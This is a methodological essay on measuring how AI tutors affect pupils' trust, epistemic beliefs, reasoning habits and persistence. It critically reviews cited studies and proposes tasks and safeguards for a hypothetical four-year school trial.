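Studies of adults disagree about whether AI help harms calibration. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes work by Fernandes and colleagues in which people did about 3 points better with AI but overestimated their performance by about 4. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people on average underestimated their scores on a final test whether or not they had received AI help, with no significant difference between the groups. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy among people who chose to ask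 for AI advice, but not in a second study where people were shown the advice without asking. People with poor calibration may be more likely to ask, in which case comparing frequent and occasional users of a tutor would be misleading.

### Costly choices and trusted sources

Pupils can agree that fairness matters without giving up anything for it. Researchers can learn more by testing whether pupils will give up something small. For example, each pupil could receive ten raffle tickets and decide whether to spend two on reading the opposing account before writing a history essay. A pupil who does so may simply be curious, or not care about raffles. Random assignment balances those differences at the start, but the tutor could also change how curious pupils are. Also letting pupils spend two tickets on something unrelated to fairness, such as an extra story, would help researchers distinguish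 a change in curiosity from a change in how much pupils value fairness.

A choice can also have consequences outside the study. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, adults could sign real petitions, some for blocking advertising on misinformation websites and some for allowing it. Asking 12-year-olds to sign political petitions would be hard to justify, but a school could let them vote on an actual rule for the debating club.

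To learn which sources pupils trust, researchers can show them conflicting answers labelled as coming from a textbook, a teacher, a classmate and an AI tutor, and ask which they would accept. Researchers need to swap the labels at random, because pupils may otherwise choose an answer for its content rather than its source. The trial's main measure of trust compares how often pupils accept correct and mistaken answers. Moses-Payne and colleagues used much the same approach in a study where pupils made judgements about aliens. After half of the judgements, pupils received advice that was correct 70% of the time and could change their answers. Adolescents followed the advice less often than children aged 8 and 9 did, but only when it was wrong.

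Direct questions about trust are harder to interpret. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) describes a scale for university students that divides trust in AI into six parts, including predictability, expected performance and the user's control. A student's total score could rise because the tutor became easier to control, even if the student was no more likely to believe what it said. Researchers who use such a scale should report each part separately.

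### Questionnaires on beliefs about knowledge

Most questionnaires about students' beliefs about knowledge descend from one that the American educational psychologist Marlene Schommer published in 1990. *Students' Beliefs About the Nature of Knowledge* (Schommer, 1989) describes the original study of 266 college and university students. Schommer proposed five separate beliefs: that knowledge is simple, that it is certain, that it comes from authority, that the ability to learn is innate, and that learning happens quickly or not at all. Students rated 63 statements, such as "Scientists can ultimately get to the truth" and "Successful students learn things quickly". Another statement, "I don't like movies that don't have an ending", was meant to detect a dislike of ambiguity.

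Schommer grouped the statements into 12 sets and used factor analysis, a method that looks for answers that rise and fall together. Four of her five beliefs emerged, but the one most relevant to an AI tutor, belief in authority, did not. Still, the questionnaire predicted how students would write a conclusion to an article that left its question open. Those who believed more strongly that knowledge is certain tended to write overly definite conclusions.

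Other researchers have struggled to reproduce her four groups. Clarebout and colleagues failed in both studies reported in *Assessing Epistemological Beliefs*. In *The Challenge of Measuring Epistemic Beliefs*, DeBacker, Crowson and colleagues tested Schommer's questionnaire on 935 college students and two successors on 795 students each. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly answers within a scale correlate. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often want at least 0.7. One set of 11 statements from Schommer's questionnaire, about seeking single answers, reached only 0.22. The successors did better, but every scale in one was below 0.7 and every scale in the other was below 0.8. Researchers also usually run a new factor analysis on every sample when they score Schommer's questionnaire, so, as DeBacker and colleagues point out, different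 studies may in effect use different instruments. A four-year trial would therefore have to fix the scoring at the start.

Defenders of another questionnaire, the Epistemological Beliefs Assessment for Physical Sciences (EBAPS), reject alpha as a test. Its designers expected a student's answers to be inconsistent, because beliefs about knowledge may depend on context. For example, a student may reasonably think that the boiling point of water is settled but the origin of the moon is not. This is a fair reply to critics who expect consistency, but it also weakens the case for adding the answers into one score. The designers would then need to show that students answer each question similarly a few weeks later.

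Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar (2026), in *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning*, gave EBAPS to students in an introductory physics course in the United States. About a week later, the students chose how they wanted a chatbot to behave during an online activity about waves. Of the 1,048 who completed both parts, 52% wanted guidance first and answers if they stayed stuck, 39.6% wanted direct answers, and 7.6% wanted guidance only. Students who wanted guidance followed by answers averaged 69.7% on EBAPS, compared with 67.9% for those who wanted direct answers.

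That difference is weak evidence of a link. The researchers ran six tests, so they also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083, which the smallest p-value, 0.009, did not meet. Reliability (alpha) ranged from 0.13 to 0.64 across the five parts of EBAPS. It was lowest for three questions on how knowledge changes, where a true effect of 0.20 SD would appear as only 0.07 SD. The students also chose before using the chatbot, so the study can't show whether chatbots change beliefs about knowledge.

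An 18-week experiment at Ming Chuan University in Taiwan, reported in *Beyond Immediate Performance* (2026), was better suited to that question. Researchers randomly assigned students in a programming course to one of three kinds of AI dialogue. One encouraged students to question the AI's answers, another to take responsibility for their own judgements, and the third resembled ordinary ChatGPT. In three phases of the course, the students answered questionnaires on trust, emotions and their beliefs about knowledge. The researchers later excluded two of the scales on beliefs about knowledge because they were unreliable. A four-year study should pilot its scales first, because discovering this problem at the end would waste years of data from them.

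The three groups' achievement did not differ significantly. Students who trusted the AI more tended to regulate their own learning less and to achieve less, perhaps because they handed work to it. But the researchers randomly assigned the dialogue, not how much students trusted the AI, so weaker students may simply have relied on it more.

### What a single question can't establish

*Evidence of a Cognitive Shift in AI Education* (Rekik, 2026) used just one question. At the first lecture of seven courses between 2020 and 2026, 471 computing students chose whether "we should invest more effort in improving" machine intelligence or human intelligence. In 2020, 41% chose human intelligence in one course and 53% in another. In 2026, 65% and 90% did. Rekik suggests that everyday experience with AI led students to value human intelligence more.

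The answers can't establish that, because the wording allows several readings. A student might choose human intelligence out of admiration for it, or because they think companies already spend enough on AI. With only two options, students also couldn't say "both equally" or show how strongly they felt. Several differently worded questions would have helped separate these possibilities and let Rekik estimate reliability.

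The comparison over time would still be flawed with more questions, because the 2020 students were at Istanbul Technical University, the later ones were at Imperial College London, and no student was followed from one year to the next. The 90% figure represents about 19 students in a class of 21. Rekik acknowledges that such a poll can't support causal claims or conclusions about students in general. The poll is a reasonable way to find a question worth studying, which a trial could then ask the same pupils every year.

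### Answers that please the researcher

A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told the study's hypothesis to a randomly chosen subset of 2,252 adults. This changed participants' guesses about the hypothesis, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour.

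That is reassuring about anonymous adults online, but less so about children at school. A tutor that says "check your sources" every day also teaches pupils the answer researchers presumably hope for, and pupils in the comparison schools aren't taught it. Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the study neutrally and having someone other than the class teacher give the test. They can also follow Woodley and colleagues and tell a random tenth of pupils in both groups what the study expects. If those pupils answer like everyone else, demand effects are probably small. A simpler check is to ask pupils at the end whether they answered as the researchers wanted, and compare the groups, as *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences* did with adults. But a pupil eager to please may deny it.

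Pupils may also give socially desirable answers, which make them look good whatever the study is about. For example, few will admit to copying a tutor's answer without reading it. Replacing names with codes and not showing teachers the answers both help. For the most sensitive questions, researchers can use a list experiment, which estimates how many pupils have done something without asking anyone to admit it directly. A random half of pupils see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The rest see the same four plus "I have handed in an AI answer without reading it". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of pupils have done so.

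This privacy makes the estimates much less precise. Suppose the reported counts have an SD of 1 in the invented trial, with 4,000 pupils in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tutor and comparison groups would extend about 9 percentage points either side of the estimate, and further after accounting for the similarity of pupils within schools. A list experiment could therefore detect only a large change in copying.

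### Learning the test

The invented trial measures science misconceptions at the start and end of each year, eight times in total. Pupils who see the same 20 claims each time may remember them. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-trial confidence game 15 times in eight weeks. They got better at the task, and their confidence rose slightly.

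If both groups improved equally through practice, the difference between them would still be accurate. But pupils with an AI tutor can ask it about the claims after the first test, and that would look like a general improvement in their beliefs. Using 5 repeated claims and 15 new ones in each of 8 tests would require 125 claims (5 + 8 × 15). If the tutor seems to help only with the repeated claims, pupils have probably learned the test. The new claims may be harder in some years, but both groups answer the same ones, so this doesn't bias the comparison.

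### Questions that change meaning

A 12-year-old who rates the statement "Scientists often change their minds" may be thinking of a science teacher, while a 16-year-old may be thinking of a researcher. *Assessing students' epistemic beliefs related to professional and school science* (2022) presents a questionnaire with pairs of matching statements, one about school science and the other about professional science. Without this separation, researchers could mistake a change in how students interpret "scientists" for a change in belief.

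Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in different groups or at different ages. The usual test treats each answer as the result of an underlying belief:

answer = starting point + strength × belief + noise

A statement's starting point is the answer expected from a pupil with an average belief, and its strength is how much the answer changes as the belief changes. Researchers estimate both for every statement at ages 12 and 16. They first check that the same statements belong together at both ages, then require each statement's strength to be equal at both ages, and finally its starting point as well (scalar invariance). After adding each requirement, they check how much worse the model fits the answers. With 8,000 pupils, a significance test would detect trivial differences, so many researchers instead use a fit index that runs from 0 to 1 and accept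 a fall of up to 0.01.

Suppose a scale has five statements, and older pupils rate one of them half a point higher than younger pupils with the same belief. The average then rises by 0.1 on the five-point scale as pupils get older, or 2.5 points out of 100. That is half of the smallest change that would matter in the invented trial, although nobody's belief has changed.

If only one or two statements fail, researchers can let those differ between the ages and keep the rest equal, or drop them, and check that the conclusion is the same either way. If most fail, researchers should not claim that the belief rose or fell between 12 and 16. They can still compare pupils of the same age with and without the tutor, provided the questions mean the same to both groups. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that comparing groups is justified only with evidence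 of scalar invariance. Researchers need to test for it in this trial too, because four years with an AI tutor could easily change what a pupil understands by "AI tutor" or "evidence". If a scale fails this test, raffle-ticket choices and ratings of specific claims are safer evidence.

### Consent and who is left out

Questions about politics and religion raise legal issues, especially when the respondents are children. In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment lists eight sensitive subjects, including the political beliefs and religious practices of pupils or their parents. If the US Department of Education funds a survey on these subjects and pupils are required to take it, a parent must first consent in writing. For other surveys on these subjects, schools that receive the department's money must generally notify parents and let them opt their children out. Some states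 have stricter rules.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs as special categories of data. Researchers need a specific legal ground to process them, such as explicit consent or a research exemption in EU or national law. Data with codes in place of names still falls under the GDPR if someone can link the codes to pupils, and a four-year study needs that link. National laws differ on when children can consent for themselves. The often-quoted age limit of 13 to 16 applies to online services offered directly to children and may not cover a school survey. In London, Moses-Payne and colleagues obtained consent from pupils under 16 and from their parents.

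Most outcomes in the invented trial, such as pupils' views on the causes of the First World War, probably don't reveal a pupil's politics or religion. But an answer to a science question about whether humans evolved might reveal a family's religion, so researchers should get legal advice on the whole questionnaire.

Requiring a signed consent form usually reduces participation, and the families who don't return it may differ from the rest. Suppose a quarter of the 4,000 pupils in each group come from families wary of the survey. These pupils average 40 out of 100 on trust in AI, the others average 60, and the tutor changes neither figure. In both groups, 80% of the other families consent. Among the wary families, 60% consent in the tutor schools, where parents have met the researchers, but only 20% do in the comparison schools. The average among participating pupils would be 56 in the tutor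 schools and about 58.5 in the comparison schools. The tutor would seem to have reduced trust by about 2.5 points, even though it had no effect.

Researchers can prevent most of this bias by collecting consent before anyone knows which schools will get the tutor. The results would still describe only the families who agreed, so where the law allows it, researchers should report how those pupils differ from the rest of the school, for example in past grades. Researchers can also put the questions on politics and religion in a separate booklet with its own consent form, so that parents can refuse those questions without withdrawing their child from the science test.

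## Measuring reasoning habits

A pupil who knows how to check a source may still rarely do it. Ability is what a pupil can do when told to, while a habit is what the pupil usually does without being told. Suppose Leila and Tom get ten claims, a set of web pages and an instruction to check every claim. Leila judges nine correctly and Tom six, so she is better at checking. A week later they get ten similar claims with no mention of checking. Tom opens a page for eight of the claims and Leila for two, so he has the stronger habit.

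An AI tutor could affect ability and habit in opposite directions. It could make pupils better at checking claims by explaining how historians compare sources, while its own usually reliable answers gave them less reason to check. Researchers on critical thinking similarly distinguish skills from dispositions, the inclination to use those skills. The two correlate only moderately, as Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, so a trial that measured only one could miss a change in the other.

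### Asking students about their own habits

A questionnaire can cover a whole term of homework in a few minutes, which no classroom task can do, but students differ in what they count as checking. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students reported that they verify what AI tells them. Two students interviewed could both honestly report this, but one went back to the original sources while the other treated agreement between different AI tools as a check. Two chatbots can easily make the same mistake.

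Researchers can learn more by asking students to describe the last time they checked an AI answer, then sorting the descriptions into categories. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) includes categories such as solving the problem again, following the AI's steps to look for errors, comparing answers with classmates, checking only when an answer looks odd, and never checking. This removes some ambiguity, but students still have to remember what they did and report it honestly, and even simple reports can be wrong. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, some participants' accounts of whether they had used AI did not match the usage logs.

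Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, studied whether routine AI use weakens students' thinking habits. Between April and June 2025 they surveyed STEM students at five North American universities, and kept 299 of 392 responses. Students rated how often they reflect on their own understanding, how much they need to know why something works, and how critically they think. They also rated their trust in generative AI and their use of it in coursework. The scales were fairly reliable, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.70 and 0.90.

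Students who used AI more reported less reflection (standardised coefficient −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less of a need to understand (−0.21). The first coefficient means that students whose AI use was one SD higher scored about 0.66 SD lower on reflection, which is a very strong link for a survey.

Choudhuri and colleagues often describe these links as effects of AI use, though they acknowledge that a one-time survey can show only associations. Heavy users may have differed from the start, as with the mathematics tutor Goblins, because students who dislike reflecting may use AI more. A third cause could also produce the link. For example, a student with a job and too many courses has less time to reflect and more reason to ask a chatbot.

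The statistical method doesn't solve this problem. Choudhuri and colleagues used structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify which variables influence which, and software estimates the strength of each link. Their model had trust influencing use, and use influencing the thinking habits. The software doesn't test the direction of these links, and a model with them reversed might fit the same answers about as well. Students also chose whether to respond, so those with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

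Surveying the same students every year would help show whether their AI use or their habits changed first. But a heavier workload in the second year could still change both, so researchers need to assign the tutor at random. Even then, questionnaires could mislead, because a tutor that teaches students what careful checking involves may make them judge themselves more strictly. They could then check more than before and still give themselves lower ratings.

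### Standardised critical-thinking tests

Standardised tests ask questions with right answers instead of relying on self-ratings. Universities and employers widely use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which covers inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments. Tests for children include the Informed Health Choices test, in which they judge claims about medical treatments.

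These tests mostly measure ability, because the questions tell people to evaluate an argument. A pupil could do well and never question an argument at home. Critics of another widely used test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, object that its formal-logic questions don't capture the messier reasoning people need in real situations. Research tests also don't affect pupils' grades, so a fall in scores may only mean that pupils have stopped trying.

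Zahra and colleagues gave the Watson-Glaser test to 14 undergraduates before and after a one-semester statistics course in 2025. The students had to think about a problem on their own, discuss it with ChatGPT and then report how their thinking had changed. By the end they rated themselves much higher. For example, their average confidence in choosing a statistical test rose from 1.57 to 2.79 on a three-point scale. Their ratings of their AI skills rose too. But on the Watson-Glaser test, their average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments and rose from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. None of these changes was statistically significant.

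The students' ratings and test scores could both be accurate, because the students rated their skills in statistics and AI, while the test measured general critical thinking. Zahra and colleagues suggest that one semester may be too short to change a general test score. They also found that most students used ChatGPT to confirm answers they had already written, which gave them little practice in questioning anything. With 14 students and no comparison group, the pilot can't show which explanation is right.

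The sequel, *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers two graduate courses in research methods. Among 18 students, average self-rated AI literacy rose from 204 to 229 out of 340. In one of the courses, 11 students also answered three factual questions before and after, and their scores did not change significantly. Zahra, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ratings improved while demonstrated performance did not, and that researchers should stop relying on students' reports of their own abilities.

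The conclusion is sensible, but these data barely support it. The students' ratings of their own critical thinking and awareness of their thinking did not change significantly either, so not all self-ratings rose. Zahra and colleagues call these two results uninformative because, with 19 students, they could reliably detect only changes of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The evidence on performance is also very limited. On one of the three questions, all 11 students answered correctly at the start, so they could not improve, and on another the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 10.

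*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial of mathematics feedback that contained AI errors. As the number of errors rose, students rated the feedback as less useful, but their measured learning did not fall in the same way. The ratings and the test concerned the same feedback, and a researcher with only the ratings would have overestimated how much the errors harmed learning.

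### Ten minutes with an AI assistant

Researchers can also set a task and record what people do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested whether people give up sooner after a short period of AI help. The experiments involved 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants were given 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the last three problems alone. Each problem had a skip button. Pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped were choosing not to try.

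This experiment's exclusion rule was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 people from the comparison group and only 6 from the AI group, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, they screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so both groups lost a source of help. The third experiment repeated this design with reading-comprehension questions, five with AI and three without.

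The table shows results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group, comparison | Effect | Skipped: AI group, comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 SD | 20%, 11% | +0.27 SD |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 SD | 10%, 7% | +0.10 SD |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 SD | 8%, 1% | +0.42 SD |

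The evidence that AI help reduced correct answers is fairly good, because the effect was significant in all three experiments. The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, which was the largest and fixed the flaw in the first, the difference in skipping was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.26 SD). Skipped problems counted as wrong, but in each experiment the extra skipping was only about half as large as the fall in correct answers. Skipping can therefore explain at most about half of that fall, and the rest came from people who tried and answered wrong.

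People may skip a problem because they can't see how to begin, so Liu and colleagues go too far in treating skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability. The comparison group had just practised on their own, while many people in the AI group had copied answers, so the comparison group may have found it easier to begin. A longer trial would need a problem on which earlier practice gives little advantage.

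How often people later skipped problems seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of problems. The 27% who reported asking for hints or clarification skipped 5%, compared with 7% in the comparison group. This fits the idea that tutors do less harm when they give hints, but people chose how to use the assistant, and the less motivated may have chosen to copy answers. The groups did about equally well on the screening problems, but three easy problems are a weak measure of motivation.

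These experiments don't show what happens over years. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort. If that change lasted, each session might add to it. But participants may instead have been briefly annoyed at losing the assistant and recovered within the hour. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because everyone took the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. Participants also had nothing to lose by skipping problems, unlike pupils preparing for an exam.

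Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no evidence that people did worse after losing access to AI, and those with less education did modestly better. This is some reason to doubt that brief AI help usually does harm. But the follow-up questions came straight after the main task and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether any effects last.

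### Performance with and without AI

How well a pupil works with AI can be a poor guide to how well they work alone. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial, students with a general chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had used AI went on to solve 0.22 fewer items a minute without it than their assisted work suggested. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a correlation of −0.31 between assisted and unassisted performance among 97 people playing a game. After playing alone, people who had earlier received AI help rated their success higher than the comparison group did, although they had not performed reliably better.

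A trial needs two versions of each task, one done with AI and one without, scored separately. Testing only unassisted work is not enough, because most pupils will have AI available as adults, and a pupil who checks claims carefully without it may stop when an assistant offers a quick answer.

Pupils doing a task know that someone is watching, which may change how they reason. Their work on one problem on one afternoon is also a noisy measure of a habit. Using several short problems would reduce the noise but leave less time for each, making persistence harder to observe.

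### Better answers and more varied ideas

The scoring can also hide a change in how students think. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that researchers from Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI ran with 1,053 first-year students. They randomly assigned whole classes to ChatGPT access, a short training game in causal reasoning, both or neither. The game taught students to explain why an idea should work and when it might fail. Students then had 45 minutes to recommend ways for the university shop to reach more alumni.

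Trained raters scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 on how well it would increase awareness and use of the shop. ChatGPT access raised the score by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 in the group with neither ChatGPT nor the training. The training did not raise the score, but when the researchers analysed the texts, they found that it increased the variety of ideas within a recommendation by about 0.5 SD and made students' ideas less like those of their classmates. ChatGPT did not clearly change how much students' ideas differed from one another.

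The scores did not reflect the benefit of the training because the marking favoured conventional answers. Recommendations tended to score lower if they explained mechanisms, considered how an idea might fail or differed from everyone else's. If researchers in a four-year trial marked history essays the same way, they could miss pupils' ideas becoming more varied or more alike. They should therefore score quality and variety separately.

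Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that students keep using a trained skill when ChatGPT is available. But the researchers had explicitly told the trained students to use what they had learned, so the trial supports only the claim that students can use the skill in that setting. Nobody tested whether they would use it unprompted a month later. The trial also had only 13 classes, three or four in each group, so one unusual class could have affected the results substantially.

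OpenAI helped run the trial and has an interest in the results. In its summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (OpenAI, 2026), the company writes that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The researchers are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that they did not trace how students reached their answers and can't tell whether students learned anything or merely obtained a better text.

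### Three tasks for the invented trial

The hypothetical trial of 80 schools could use three tasks, each with one version done without AI and one done with it. In the AI version, pupils in both groups of schools use the same assistant, which is new to all of them and gives an answer whenever they ask. Pupils with the tutor will still have more practice talking to an AI, so everyone gets a short introduction first. The trial's main results come from the versions without AI.

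| Task | Without AI | With AI | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 20 minutes, with a hint button and an answer button | A similar problem, with the assistant | Minutes before asking for the answer (0–20) |
| Search | 20 claims and a closed set of web pages | 20 new claims and new pages, plus the assistant | Claims checked against a page (0–20) |
| Tutor's errors | 20 answers from an AI tutor, 10 with a mistake, and textbook pages | 20 new answers and new textbook pages, plus the assistant | Percentage of correct answers accepted minus percentage of mistakes accepted |

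One way to measure persistence is to time how long pupils work on a hard problem before taking the answer, up to a limit of 20 minutes. They might have to work out the rules of an invented number system from a few examples. The problem should be outside the syllabus, so that pupils who have learned more mathematics don't have a large advantage, and hard enough that few pupils solve it in that time. Asking for a hint doesn't stop the clock, because it can be a good way to keep going. A pupil who takes a hint after 6 minutes and the answer after 11 scores 11. Pupils who solve the problem, or are still working when time runs out, score 20.

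Some pupils will stop working without pressing the button. If a pupil enters nothing for five minutes, the software can count their last entry as the time they stopped. This requires pupils to do their rough work on the screen. Pupils who give up have to stay in the room and read quietly, or the task would partly measure how much they wanted to leave. In the AI version, the clock stops when a pupil first asks the assistant for the answer.

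The search task asks pupils only to decide which of 20 plausible-sounding claims are true. Half are false. For five of the false claims, the first search result is a page the researchers wrote to support the claim, while two better-sourced pages contradict it. The main score is the number of claims for which a pupil opens at least one page for five seconds or more before deciding.

A pupil who opened only the first result each time would score 20 and still believe all five planted pages. The second score, from 0 to 5, therefore counts how many planted claims the pupil rejected after opening another page. In the AI version, asking the assistant doesn't count towards either score, but researchers record it separately because some pupils will consider it checking.

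Researchers then measure ability by giving pupils ten new claims, telling them to compare at least two pages for each, and counting how many they judge correctly. This part has to come second because the instruction would reveal what the first part measures. If pupils with the tutor check fewer claims unprompted than pupils without it, but do equally well when told to check, the tutor has probably weakened the habit but not the ability. A teacher might then give regular reminders to check instead of more lessons on how to judge a source.

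**The tutor's errors.** Pupils see 20 short answers labeled "AI tutor" and accept or reject each one. The score is the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, so a pupil who rejects everything gets zero. Students can also reject too much. In 46 of 315 quiz conversations in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly. They did this more often than they followed an incorrect suggestion.

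The mistakes must be neither obvious nor impossible to find. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) had people learn statistics from a chatbot programmed to make some errors. Most struggled to notice them, even with reading materials and the internet. If nearly every pupil in the trial missed every mistake, the task could not detect a harmful effect of the tutor. Researchers should therefore test the answers on other pupils first and make sure the textbook pages contain what pupils need to find each mistake.

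Researchers should also record why a pupil accepted a mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance when comparing studies of AI errors. In this task, pupils could show these by marking an answer as doubtful, opening a textbook page to check it, and using it in a follow-up question. A pupil who doubts an answer but uses it anyway may need more time or knowledge, while one who never doubts it may trust the tutor too much.

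Pupils do the version without AI first and the version with AI a week later, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that losing an assistant can affect people for the next few minutes. For the same reason, most pupils should not use the tutor on the morning of the first version. A random tenth of pupils in the tutor schools could do the hard problem straight after a tutor lesson. If these pupils gave up early and the others did not, the tutor would have a brief after-effect, but there would be no sign of a lasting change in habit.

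Pupils do the first two tasks eight times in four years and the third task three times, so they will eventually realise that some pages and answers are false. Once a year, teachers could therefore set a shorter search task as ordinary homework, with new planted pages and no mention of the study. Parents would have to know in advance that the trial includes such exercises. Researchers should also tell pupils afterwards which claims were false, so that nobody keeps a new misconception. These corrections may teach pupils to check more. Both groups get them, so the comparison remains fair, but pupils in the trial may become more careful than pupils elsewhere.

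## Recording what the tutor says and how much students use it

Suppose the invented trial ends after four years and pupils in both groups of schools give the alliance system the same weight as a cause of the First World War. The tutor may have explained the war to thousands of pupils without changing anyone's mind. Or hardly any pupils may have asked it about the war, in which case a school whose pupils used it more might get a different result. Researchers can't tell which happened if they recorded only which schools had the tutor.

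Low use can also hide a large effect on a few pupils. If the tutor's account of the war moved the pupils who read it by 10 points out of 100, but only 20% read it, the average across all pupils would move by 2 points. That is below the trial's 5-point threshold for an effect large enough to matter.

Students often use AI tutors very little. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in American school districts. Some children worked on the platform alone, while others also had a human tutor who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. Of the children working alone, only 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the platform, even though they had scheduled time for it. They averaged about 2 and 5 minutes a week respectively, compared with the 30 the provider recommends. The human tutors increased use by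 only about 22 minutes in one district and 98 in the other over the whole programme, and reading scores didn't improve. Without the usage records, readers might have concluded that extra practice on the platform doesn't help.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tracked use in much more detail. They studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that is built into the exercises on the non-profit website Khan Academy and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software but without an AI tutor. The trial had 53 clusters, each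 made up of one grade in one school, and 28 of them had Khanmigo.

Being assigned to Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The evidence for an effect is moderate, with a p-value of 0.039 by the main method and 0.051 by one better suited to a small number of clusters. Over a school year, the gain was about 0.06 SD. It was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions stayed in the analysis, which diluted the effect. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that participating for the whole second year raised scores by 0.14 SD.

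These gains don't show that conversations with the AI helped, because practice alone could explain all of them. Students with Khanmigo also did about 30 minutes a week of Khan Academy exercises matched to their level, and they gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

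The message records make this explanation more likely. They cover 563 students in the second year, of whom 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained little mathematics:

| Type of student message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
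| Short answer to Khanmigo's own question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The students sent 94,485 messages during exercises, or about 168 each over the year. On average, only about 24 of each student's messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. If Oreopoulos and Low had also measured persistence and found no change, they would have learned little about the effect of several hundred real exchanges with a tutor, because few students had that many.

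Even a detailed count of use can be hard to interpret. A student who types "48" in reply to a tutor's question may be making as little effort as possible, or may be doing exactly what the tutor asked. Oreopoulos and Low point out that they can't distinguish the two with their data.

According to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan has acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he argues that Khanmigo worked as designed for students who engaged with it. The redesigned version prompts students to explain their thinking instead of waiting for them to ask for help.

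### When the tutor changes during a trial

Khan Academy made one such change during the trial. Until 29 January 2026, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo. From then on, it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. The estimated effect was 0.02 SD in the term before the switch and 0.07 SD in the term after it. This increase is weak evidence that the new default helped, because students did not detectably send more messages after the switch, and the differences between the trial's five terms were well within what chance would produce.

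The comparison between the groups is still fair after a change like this, but the trial estimates something different. The second-year result averages over two versions of Khanmigo, and a school buying it afterwards will get only the later one. To estimate the effect of the new default itself, Khan Academy would have had to introduce it first in a randomly chosen half of the classes with Khanmigo.

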